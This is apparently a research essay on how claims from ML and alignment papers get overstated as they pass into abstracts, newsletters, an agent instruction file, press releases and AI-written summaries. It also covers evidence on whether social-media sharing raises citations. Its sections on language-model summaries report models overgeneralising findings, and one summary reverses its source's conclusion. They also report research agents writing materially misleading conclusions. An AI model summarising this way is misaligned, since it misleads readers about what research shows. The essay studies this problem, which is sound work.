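SimPO's abstract, unchanged in the conference proceedings, reports that the method beats DPO "by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2". In the four main comparisons, the length-controlled leads were 6.4, 5.3, 4.4 and 3.8 points, an average of about 5. "Up to" is therefore accurate, and the abstract could have cited a larger number, since the largest lead in raw win rate was 9.9 points. Later in the paper, Meng and colleagues give the more useful result that SimPO beat the best rival method in each comparison by 3.6 to 4.8 points.

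The same abstract says, less carefully, that SimPO "consistently and significantly outperforms existing approaches". This is a stronger claim than the results support, whether or not SimPO's lead is real. On Arena-Hard, with one of the two Mistral models, a DPO variant called CPO scored 22.6% and SimPO 21.0%. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this in their results and suggest that the test may favour CPO's answers because they are about 50% longer. On MT-Bench, a third chat test, several rivals tied with SimPO or did slightly better, though Meng and colleagues attribute small differences there to chance. "Significantly" also suggests a statistical test, and the main results table reports none.

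DAIR.AI, which publishes a weekly list of AI papers, shows the abstract beside a one-sentence summary. According to that summary, the paper "demonstrates" that SimPO beats methods such as DPO and "claims" to have produced the best open model with 8 billion parameters. Oddly, DAIR.AI endorses the first claim but distances itself from the second. It took "demonstrate" from the abstract but left out "consistently and significantly", which makes the claim a little more modest. It also left out every number, model and test. The 8-billion-parameter claim probably comes from an earlier version of the paper, since the published abstract highlights a model with 9 billion parameters.

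The largest changes are in an instruction file that Orchestra Research wrote to teach AI research agents how to train a model with SimPO. In the description at the top, Orchestra Research credits SimPO with "better performance (+6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0)", leaving out "up to", the models, and the fact that the figure is length-controlled. The file then gives a recipe for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on which SimPO's length-controlled lead was only 4.4 points. An agent that trusted the description would expect a lead nearly 50% larger than that.

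Lower down in the file, where Orchestra Research advises the agent on choosing between SimPO, DPO, PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), it describes SimPO as "Simplest, best performance". Meng and colleagues didn't compare SimPO with PPO or GRPO, and they say in a footnote that they leave the PPO comparison to future work. The file lists no paper other than SimPO's own as a resource, so the claim has no visible source, which seems worse than leaving out "up to".

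Playbooks, the site that hosts the file, adds an overview with the milder phrase "reported improvements on AlpacaEval 2.0". SkillsCat, another registry, carries the same file, including the "+6.4 points". Someone searching for SimPO who finds both copies might mistake them for two independent sources that agree.

### A rule that two readers could apply

A fair test for overstatement needs a rule that two people could apply separately to any paper and its summary and usually get the same answer. Without such a rule, a critic can choose an example first and then find fault with its wording.

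The best model for studying this comes from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared press releases and news stories with the papers behind them. For claims of cause and effect, the study rated the main claim in the title and first two sentences of each release or story on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is low on the scale, "might increase cancer risk" is higher and "increases cancer risk" is at the top. A release counted as exaggerated if its claim rated higher than the one in the paper's abstract and discussion.

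Two people separately coded about a quarter of the material and agreed 91% of the time. Their kappa averaged 0.88, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (2012), Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues asked a looser question, whether a text contained "spin" that emphasised a treatment's benefits, and their kappa averaged only 0.56. The studies differ in other ways, but this suggests that coders agree more when they compare wording than when they judge whether a text is spun.

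Seven points may still be too fine. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, cite an experiment in which readers did not reliably distinguish "associated with", "linked to" and "might increase". A change of wording that readers don't notice can't do much to their beliefs. For alignment papers, three levels are probably enough:

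| Feature | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A typical gain or a range | The best case, marked as such | The best case, unmarked |
| Scope | Names the models and the tests | Names only the models or only the tests | Names neither, or includes cases that nobody tested |
| Certainty | Gives a margin of error or a hedge | Reports what happened in the tests | States a general truth |

The coders then follow four steps:

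1. Take the summary's title and first two sentences, or the whole summary if it is shorter, and find the main claim about results.
2. Find the matching claim in the abstract and the matching numbers in the results.
3. Score the summary and the abstract on each feature, and decide the highest score that the results would justify. If a text gives no number, skip size.
4. Where the summary scores higher than the results justify, mark an overstatement. It is inherited if the abstract scores at least as high as the summary, and added if the abstract scores lower.

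Applied to SimPO, the rule gives these scores:

| Text | Size | Scope | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score the results justify | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Abstract | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| DAIR.AI's summary | – | 2 | 2 |
| Orchestra Research's file | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Playbooks' overview | – | 1 | 1 |

Meng and colleagues overstated how certain their finding was, and DAIR.AI and Orchestra Research repeated the overstatement. Orchestra Research also overstated the finding's size, and every account after the abstract overstated its scope to some degree.

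That last result shows a weakness of the rule. Hardly any one-sentence summary has room for both the models and the tests, so nearly all would fail on scope. A single figure combining the three features would then be close to 100% and mean very little, so it is better to report them separately. The rule also misses "best performance" because the phrase appears too far down the file. To catch it, the coders would have to score it as a separate claim.

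We can't use these four texts to estimate how often summaries overstate alignment papers. They all concern one paper, and they are interesting because the wording changed between them. Estimating the rate would require a sample chosen without looking at the wording first.

### Rates from health research

To study exaggeration in health news, Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with 668 related news stories. They counted advice more direct than the paper's, causal claims stronger than the paper's when the data showed only a correlation, and conclusions about humans from research on animals or cells. Bratton and colleagues, whose team included several of the same people, repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015, and this time two people coded everything.

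| Exaggeration | Releases, 2011 | Releases, 2014–15 | News if release exaggerated / if not, 2011 | News if release exaggerated / if not, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 51% | 58% / 17% | 49% / 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 27% | 81% / 18% | 82% / 16% |
| Humans from animals or cells | 36% | 21% | 86% / 10% | 72% / 9% |

The figures for causal claims hardly moved. The link between releases and news disappeared for advice, and Bratton and colleagues think the definition of exaggerated advice caused this. If a study connects chocolate with a lower risk of disease, a press officer may sensibly add that people shouldn't overindulge, but the coders had to count this as exaggerated because it wasn't in the paper. Claims about humans probably dropped because many of the universities had promised in the meantime to mention animal research openly.

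Neither study shows that exaggerated releases cause exaggerated news. Journalists might have found the same temptations in the papers themselves.

Exaggerated releases also didn't seem to get more coverage. In 2011, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims got into the news, compared with 50% of the others, a difference well within chance. In the later sample, the figures were 57% and 56%. Bratton and colleagues mention a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, so the question is still open. If the British result held for alignment papers, exaggerated claims could reach many readers just because they are common, without spreading further than modest ones.

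These rates come from medicine and psychology, and there is no good reason to expect the same percentages in alignment. Most alignment papers get no university press release. Their authors announce them in threads and company blog posts, and no one seems to have compared those with the papers in this way.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

A recent dispute concerns a psychology study of AI use. On 9 October 2026 the University of California, Berkeley issued a press release headlined "Using AI for just 10 minutes erodes your ability to persist at hard things". The study, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people.

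In one of the experiments, people answered five reading questions with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, then three more without it. A control group answered all eight without AI, with a sidebar of general test tips that was also removed before the last three. After exclusions, 168 people remained. On the last three questions, the AI group solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, and write that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

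Cutts (2026), in *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?*, reports that the biologist Carl Bergstrom objected that the headline suggested lasting damage, when people had only given up sooner on questions that carried no penalty for wrong answers. He compared the design to giving one group of diggers shovels and another group trowels, then taking the shovels away halfway through. Rachit Dubey, one of the study's authors, replied that the press was misrepresenting the work and that "we never advocate for that language". Bergstrom answered that authors can't vet a newspaper story, but they can vet what a university press office writes about them and are responsible for it.

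Bergstrom seems mostly right about the headline. "Erodes your ability" suggests an effect that persists, and the paper leaves that open. Under the coding rule, though, part of the overstatement comes from the paper itself, because its title states a general truth in the present tense. Even in the version dated 13 October, after the dispute began, Liu and colleagues write that earlier work had not examined "how AI use erodes cognitive processes and undermines autonomous thought", and that their study fills this gap. Dubey never endorsed the claim about ten minutes, but his own paper does use the verb "erodes".

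Other writers had been covering the study since the spring, and their claims differed. Cramer (2026), in *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*, made a claim about the brain, which the study had not measured. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* described the effect as a loss of motivation. The Decoder's headline, *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine*, kept an important condition, since the people who asked the AI directly for answers did worst.

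Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains* noted that the study had not yet been peer reviewed, but quoted the paper as saying that "sustained AI use erodes the motivation and persistence that drive long-term learning". In the paper's October version, the sentence containing those words begins with "If". Engadget worked from an earlier version, which may have been worded differently. If the wording was the same, Engadget quoted the words accurately but presented a warning as a finding by leaving out the "If".

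The criticism spread less widely than the headline. On 14 October, three days after Bergstrom's posts, Zhang (2026) reported the ten-minute claim to Chinese readers in *用10分钟AI，人类专注力就打折* (roughly, "Ten minutes of AI cuts human concentration") without mentioning the dispute.

### Whether the fault lies upstream

Newsletter writers and people who run aggregators could reply that they mostly repeat what authors and press offices give them, and there is good evidence for this. Yavchitz and colleagues studied 70 press releases about randomised medical trials. They found spin in 26 of the 28 releases for papers whose abstracts had spin in the conclusion, compared with 7 of the other 42. After they adjusted for trial size and journal type, spin in the abstract was the only factor that still predicted spin in the release. Sumner and colleagues likewise put most of the responsibility on scientists,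 because scientists help to draft university releases and approve them.

Machine learning abstracts may be exaggerating more than they used to. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) counted words that express importance, novelty and similar qualities in abstracts from NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, and rose much more slowly in arXiv papers from other fields. The count measures tone and doesn't show whether the claims are accurate, since an abstract can correctly call a result "novel".

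This reply only partly defends secondary coverage. People read press releases instead of the paper, so blaming press offices still blames secondary coverage. But a summary that repeats an overstated abstract leaves a reader no worse off if they would otherwise have read only the abstract. This removes a significant part of the blame from summarisers, including DAIR.AI for its use of "demonstrates".

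Secondary coverage can also add exaggeration that its source doesn't contain. The published SimPO abstract includes "up to", which Orchestra Research dropped. In the British health studies, between 9% and 18% of news stories exaggerated causes or conclusions about humans even when the press release had not. Authors sometimes object in advance. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* asked journalists to avoid words like "brain rot" and "damage" because the paper never used them (quoted in Willison, 2025).

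For alignment, the evidence for premise 3 is a few traced cases and rates borrowed from medicine. The cases make it believable that summaries often overstate results, but they don't show how often. Measuring the rate would not take very much work. If a third of summaries overstated the size of a gain, a random sample of 100 would estimate the rate to within about nine percentage points. Sumner and colleagues needed three to four hours to code each paper with its press release and news stories. At that pace, one coder would need 300 to 400 hours for 100 alignment papers, and probably fewer, since most of the summaries are only a few sentences long.

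## Summaries written by language models

Language models now write many of the summaries that readers see. Studies of how these summaries change a paper's claims are larger than any such studies of newsletters or posts, but they mostly cover medical papers.

### How a model produces a digest

A typical aggregator, like the system Du and colleagues built, sends a language model a paper's title and abstract, and sometimes its full text. The prompt might be "Summarise the main finding in one sentence", and the aggregator can publish the answer without anyone reading it.

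A summary can lose a finding's conditions at each step. If the aggregator sends only the abstract, the model can't report anything that appears only in the results. SimPO's abstract, for example, includes "by up to 6.4 points", but not the 4.4-point lead with Llama-3-Instruct or any standard error. A prompt that asks for one sentence leaves little room to name the models and tests involved. Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same paper and prompt can produce a hedged sentence on one run and an unhedged claim on another. *Not too long do read* (2025), a test of very short machine summaries of papers, found "significant instability" in the results, including large swings in length.

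Hugging Face's one-sentence summaries can omit a paper's qualifications and the details of its findings. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can recognise unsound research plans. It uses 1,099 machine learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a conference and labelled with the reviewers' scores. The abstract limits what the benchmark measures to "recoverable proposal-stage soundness", roughly the part of a plan's quality that one can still reconstruct from the finished paper. The AI-generated summary on the paper's Hugging Face page replaces this term with "methodological validity" and mentions "persistent optimism bias in current models". It gives the paper's subject, but not which models Ho and colleagues tested or how large the bias was.

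A summary can also match one version of a paper and not another. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals by language models with the papers that human researchers went on to publish. On Hugging Face, the model Inkling-Small summarizes the result as AI agents that "match human communities in broad directions". The abstract directly below describes agents that "fall well short" of those communities in both the literature they cite and the ideas they state. The summary fits much better with another version of the abstract, which reports that the models' proposals can cite as diversely as a community and take up its tasks and methods.

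### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

The main study of machine summaries is Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They had ten models summarise some or all of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Three of the models also summarised 100 full medical articles. Repeated runs and different prompts brought the total to 4,900 summaries.

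Two coders then recorded whether each text contained a "generalized" conclusion, which could take three forms:

- **Generic claims** describe a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- **Present-tense claims** turn what happened in a study into something that happens generally. One abstract reported that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats, and a summary changed this to "does not significantly increase".
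- **Action-guiding claims** turn a finding into advice. "OCD patients benefit from CBT" becomes "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients".

A third coder checked 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models. Agreement was high, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.95. The coders judged only whether a summary was broader than its source, not whether a conclusion was justified.

All ten models summarised the 100 medical abstracts. The table shows the share of texts with a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee gave only some of the models the accuracy prompt, an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

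| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in "26–73% of cases". They got these figures by taking the percentage of each model's summaries that contained a generalised conclusion and subtracting the 20% of abstracts that already had one, so Llama's 93% became 73%. This understates the worst result, because only 80 of the abstracts lacked a generalised conclusion, and with the accuracy prompt Llama added one to 73 of those 80.

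The accuracy prompt raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.90 overall (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26), and by model, it raised them for every model that received it except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. A third prompt, which told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference overall. Setting the temperature (which controls how random the wording is) to zero cut the odds by 76%, but many chatbot sites don't let users change it.

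GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three versions of Claude did well, in that their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This is clearly true of Claude 2 but more doubtful for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries contained generalised conclusions twice as often as the abstracts did. ChatGPT-4.5 produced only one more such summary than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet Peters and Chin-Yee count it among the six models that did significantly worse than the abstracts. ChatGPT-4.5's p-value of 0.047 was also above the corrected threshold of 0.025 that they had set for this analysis.

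### "Nearly five times more likely"

For the 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared machine summaries with human ones from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts summarise new research for other experts. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the machine summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Their abstract describes this odds ratio as "nearly five times more likely".

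That wording is too strong, because an odds ratio compares odds, not likelihoods. Odds are the number of texts with a feature divided by the number without it. With the simple prompt, 89 of Llama 3.3's summaries had a generalised conclusion and 11 did not, so the odds were about 8. For the abstracts, the odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is therefore about 32, although generalised conclusions were only about 4.5 times as common in the summaries. If 30% of the human summaries of full articles had contained a generalised conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the machine summaries did, a little over twice as many.

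*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is about how language models overstate what their sources support. Its review of earlier work repeats the phrase "nearly five times more likely" just after mentioning the ten models and 4,900 summaries, but leaves out that this comparison covered three models and only medical articles.

### Whether broader means wrong

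In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that Peters and Chin-Yee counted changes of wording as errors. Abstracts in elite medical journals are about the most guarded prose in science. Researchers routinely go further in the discussion sections of the same papers, and many readers want a summary to interpret the findings a little too.

The study's own examples partly support him. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" less cancer among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek changed "was" to "is", which would mislead hardly anyone. Another abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option", dropping the doses, the period and the comparison. The study counted both changes as overgeneralisations,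 so the true rate of overstatement is probably lower than the published one, though by an unknown amount.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of journals. Of the 100 multidisciplinary abstracts, 88 already contained a generalised conclusion. With the simple prompt, the four models that summarised them each produced between 83 and 91 summaries containing such a conclusion, so overall they added almost no generalisation. Nearly all the broadening occurred in summaries of medical abstracts, which were more careful to begin with.

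Machine learning abstracts are probably more like the multidisciplinary ones, since researchers conventionally write claims like "SimPO outperforms DPO" in the present tense. A model can hardly make that sentence more general. It can still drop "up to" or the names of the tested models, but neither change would affect the coding if the abstract already counted as generalised. Finding little overgeneralisation in the same study of alignment papers therefore wouldn't be very reassuring.

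The *Journal Watch* summaries used as the human comparison also set a high standard. They did not differ significantly from the original articles, whereas in the British studies of health news, between a fifth and a half of university press releases exaggerated, depending on the type of claim. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers might do worse than the experts in their comparison. Machine summaries could therefore be less careful than a specialist's and still better than a typical press release.

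All ten models in the study are now old. Grawitch used the study's three prompts to have two newer models, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarize the study itself, and the same broadening "did not reliably appear". He calls this anecdotal because it covered only one article. No one seems to have repeated the full experiment with models from late 2026, or to have run it on machine learning papers.

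### Newer models and longer reports

The closest recent evidence comes from Singha Roy and colleagues, who tested seven current systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations. Many of the questions were about machine learning. Writing these reports is harder than summarising a single paper, because the system has to combine sources that may disagree.

Singha Roy and colleagues used language models to extract each report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one model searched the cited documents for support while another searched for limits and contrary evidence. A judge model then rated how far the conclusion went beyond the combined evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The researchers consider a score of 3 or more materially misleading.

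Across four sets of questions, the share of conclusions that reached that level was 23 to 32% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, 45 to 60% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, and 85 to 93% for Google's Gemini Deep Research. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarising science, but their advice may not hold for newer versions or for this kind of task.

In one case, the question was whether image tokens or the diffusion model Stable Diffusion seemed more promising for training models on both text and images. The report's answer was image tokens. One of its sources was a paper on Emu3, which uses image tokens. People preferred Emu3's pictures to those of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, but a table in the paper shows that Emu3 scored lower on an automatic test. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more overstatement when the question asked the system to choose between two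 options. People ask chatbots this kind of question when they ask whether SimPO is better than DPO.

The percentages depend on the judge model. A human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored that high, so the true rates could be much lower. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) also cites evidence that language models give inflated scores to text resembling their own, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the ranking of companies.

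Part of the explanation is that Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited, and Luna opened 19%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, so it often didn't receive the part of a paper that lists the limitations.

This problem is partly fixable. On one set of questions, 61% of Sonnet 5's conclusions were materially misleading. The share fell to 44% when Singha Roy and colleagues told the model to match its claims to the evidence, to 51% when they gave it the full text of its sources, and to 25% when they did both. For Luna, both changes together cut the share from 29% to 12%. So a prompt that asks for care doesn't always backfire, and it seems to work best when the model has the whole paper. An aggregator that sends the model only abstracts loses much of this benefit.

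### How readers take an unqualified claim

Changes in generality matter only if readers notice them. Readers in earlier experiments often missed the difference between "linked to" and "might increase", but people seem to read generic claims as applying more widely. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each person read some as generic claims ("statins reduce the risk"), some in the past tense and some with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, and they rated past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than generic ones and hedged versions 0.30 points lower.

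Readers also interpreted the same generic sentence differently. Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated generic claims 0.32 points less widely applicable, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points less. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points more widely applicable than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 0.53 points more. On a separate scale of credibility, ChatGPT-5 rated the claims more than one point higher than laypeople did.

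Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a significant, medium-sized effect. Among human respondents, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic claim. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare claim in 52% of its runs, often because that wording was more "confident" and easier for non-experts to use, but DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests".

Outside readers may likewise interpret "DPO outperforms PPO" more broadly than alignment researchers do. But the groups of people differed by less than half a point, and the experts were mostly judging research from psychology or medicine. Scientists from other fields fell between the experts and the laypeople, but there were too few of them to draw a conclusion.

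### The wrong university and the wrong number

Some summaries get basic facts wrong. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a 2025 critique by three researchers, covers seven papers that had used reinforcement learning to improve language models. A web page with the same title attributes the critique to a team led by the University of California, Berkeley, and gives the number of papers as 12.

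Nobody knows who or what wrote the page. The byline is "Nora Wang", and the one-line biography would fit a writer on almost any subject. Several sentences use the critique's full title as if it were an ordinary phrase, which suggests that someone wanted the page to appear in searches for that title.

Readers who found this page first would still learn that weak baselines can make new methods look good. But they would also think the critique came from a famous university and covered five more papers than it did. Both errors make the critique seem weightier than it was, so in this case the exaggeration favours the sceptics.

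### Letting a model choose the papers

People can also ask a model which papers are worth reading. No one seems to have tested how well models do this for alignment papers, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something similar with proposals for AI safety research. Experienced safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

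The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with them 77% of the time. To get this figure, they took each proposal's score from a researcher who had not taken part in the discussion behind the label, and checked whether the preferred proposal still scored higher. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

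With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. Fable 5's narrow lead over chance may therefore be noise, but it probably did worse than the researchers. Two other strong models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance.

Curators choose between finished papers, which come with results, rather than between proposals. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project, comes closer to this task. It had models compare summaries of papers and predict which would gather citations faster, and they were "quite bad" at it. The project's developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research, so a model could predict them badly and still choose good papers.

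A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 could not search the web. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. That figure includes close calls, which Baig and colleagues later removed, so it isn't directly comparable with Fable 5's 60%. But it suggests that a human curator who picks papers quickly and alone may not be much more reliable than a model.

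## Whether being shared raises a paper's citations

A curator's choice of papers matters only if it changes what researchers read and use. Premise 4 is that coverage raises a paper's citations and the adoption of its method, whatever the paper's quality. Most of the evidence is about citations because they are easier to count than adoption. Most of it also concerns posts on Twitter (now X), not newsletters or digests.

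Papers with more tweets do tend to have more citations. *Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research* reports this for 1,599 papers from twenty ecology journals. Such a correlation has three possible explanations:

- Selection: people share papers that would have gathered many citations anyway.
- Exposure: sharing puts a paper in front of researchers who would have missed it, and some of them cite it.
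- Fame: well-known authors and laboratories attract both posts and citations.

Only exposure supports premise 4, and the ecology data contain a hint against it. The number of tweets about a paper predicted its citations, but the number of followers those tweets could reach did not. If tweets worked by exposure, reach should matter a good deal. (The two measures overlapped, with a correlation of 0.65, so the analysis may not have been able to separate them.)

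Likes predict citations less well than tweets do. Guandalino, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *GitScholar*, compared likes on tweets about some 52,000 arXiv papers with the papers' citations a year later. The rank correlation was −0.10, or 0.04 excluding papers with no likes. It was 0.26 for stars on GitHub, where programmers share code and bookmark projects. However, the tweets date from 2010 to 2019, before most of the growth in AI papers.

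### Two curators and their matches

Weissburg and colleagues have the most relevant data, which cover papers shared by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who both post new machine learning papers to large audiences. Papers that AK posted had about 1.7 times the median citations of similar unshared papers, and papers that Komatsuzaki posted had about 2.6 times.

The result depends heavily on how similar the unshared papers were to the shared ones. Weissburg and colleagues matched them on nine variables. Both papers in a pair had to have the same year, venue and open-access status, and similar numbers of authors. The first authors had to fall in the same bands for citations and h-index, as did the most prominent authors. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) From the remaining candidates, the researchers chose the paper whose title and abstract were closest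 in meaning to the shared paper's, as measured by a language model.

Matching removes the most obvious effects of selection and fame, such as those from comparing a famous professor's conference paper with a student's workshop paper, but subtler ones remain. Weissburg and colleagues had too little data on authors' institutions to match on them, so a paper from a famous company could have a match from an obscure department. Matched papers could also differ in topic. One pair in their appendix joins a paper on how much training data language models memorise with a paper on why data augmentation helps. Anyone who later wrote about memorisation had a reason to cite only the first, whether or not Komatsuzaki had posted it.

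Every shared paper was on arXiv, but the nine variables also don't include whether or when the matched paper was posted there. A paper that goes online six months before its conference has six extra months to collect citations.

### What review scores can correct

Weissburg and colleagues knew that matching wasn't enough, so they tried to correct for hidden differences with a negative control, an outcome that the hidden differences should affect but sharing should not. They used the average score that conference reviewers gave each paper. If shared papers also have better scores, sharing can't be the reason, so the difference measures how much better the shared papers were to begin with.

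The estimate is

$$(Y_{\text{shared}} - Y_{\text{unshared}}) - (N_{\text{shared}} - N_{\text{unshared}})$$

Here *Y* is the proportion of papers in each group with citations above some cut-off, and *N* is the proportion with review scores above some cut-off. In an invented example, 60% of shared papers and 41% of unshared papers are highly cited, a gap of 19 points. If 52% of shared papers and 48% of unshared papers have high review scores, the correction subtracts this 4-point difference and leaves an effect of 15 points.

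Without the correction, shared papers were 19 points more likely to be in the top half for citations (95% interval 15 to 24), 16 points more likely to be in the top quarter (13 to 20), and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth (6 to 12). The corrected effects were smaller, but none of their intervals included zero. Weissburg and colleagues plot the corrected effects without stating the numbers.

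Only 939 of the 7,222 pairs had review scores for both papers. The scores in those pairs did not differ significantly, and Weissburg and colleagues concluded that they had "effectively controlled for paper quality". They also took the lower estimates as a sign that the correction worked. But the correction lowers the estimate only to the extent that the shared papers scored higher, so they were relying on a difference they had just treated as absent. Both statements can be roughly true if the difference was small, but then the correction could hardly have lowered the estimate much.

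The more serious problem is that the correction assumes hidden factors shift citations and review scores by the same number of points. Weissburg and colleagues give "novelty, contribution, hype" as examples of these factors. Reviewers may well reward novelty and contribution, but hype from a catchy name, a released model or a famous laboratory can bring in citations without impressing reviewers nearly as much. Suppose that hype makes shared papers 12 points more likely to be highly cited but only 2 points more likely to have a high score. The correction then removes 2 points and leaves the other 10 attributed to sharing.

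The error could also run in the opposite direction. The curators posted half of their papers within a day of the preprint, often before a conference had accepted them, so some reviewers may have seen the posts. If the posts raised the scores, the correction would remove part of a real effect. This is probably the smaller problem, because the scores hardly differed.

Weissburg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't settle whether the curators caused the extra citations without a randomised trial. Their data are good evidence that papers the curators posted about tend to be cited more than similar papers, but weaker evidence that the posts are the cause.

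### Letting chance choose the papers

In a randomised trial, papers are shared at random, so selection and fame can't systematically favour the shared or the unshared papers. Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) ran such a trial in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*. Eleven life scientists, with an average of about 15,000 Twitter followers at the start, each picked a journal. In each of ten rounds, a coordinator drew five recent papers at random from each journal. The scientist tweeted about one in their usual style and left the other four as controls. This produced 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls.

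The tweets led some people to open the papers. In the five journals with download data, tweeted papers had 3.9 times as many downloads as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as many the next day. After three years, the tweeted papers averaged 13.4 citations on Google Scholar and the controls 12.0, a difference of 12% (p = 0.157). On Web of Science, which covers fewer sources, the averages were 8.6 and 8.0, a difference of 7% (p = 0.258).

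Branch and colleagues infer from this that the scientific literature appears "resilient to attention gaming", but the trial was too small to support that. The p-values imply 95% intervals for the effect on citations of roughly −11% to 34% in Google Scholar and −15% to 30% in Web of Science, so tweeting could have raised citations by a quarter without the trial detecting it.

Branch and colleagues discuss this weakness and estimate that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted papers to detect the Google Scholar difference and 770 to detect the Web of Science one. These numbers are too low. At those sizes, a gain exactly as large as the observed one would just reach significance, so a trial would miss a real gain of that size about half the time. For the usual 80% chance of detecting it, they would have needed around 700 and 1,600 tweeted papers.

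The table compares this trial with five others. The public health and headache results come from Branch and colleagues' review of earlier trials, and the cardiology and thoracic surgery results come from reanalyses.

| Field | Papers | Promotion | Difference in citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 130 | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | +13% (p = 0.70) |
| Cardiology | 694 | Twitter, with a day of free access | +13% (95% interval −5% to 33%) |
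| Thoracic surgery | 112 | Tweets by a network of surgeons | +12% (p = 0.47) |
| Headache | 48 | Press releases, social media, blogs and more | +11% to +19%, depending on the database (p = 0.18 to 0.04) |
| Life sciences | 550 | One tweet by a scientist | +12% (p = 0.16) |
| Neurosurgery | 177 | One post by the journal | −25% (p = 0.25) |

The neurosurgery figures come from *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*. In a seventh trial, *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, 80 promoted papers and 82 controls both had a median of one citation after a year.

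### Two trials that first reported clear gains

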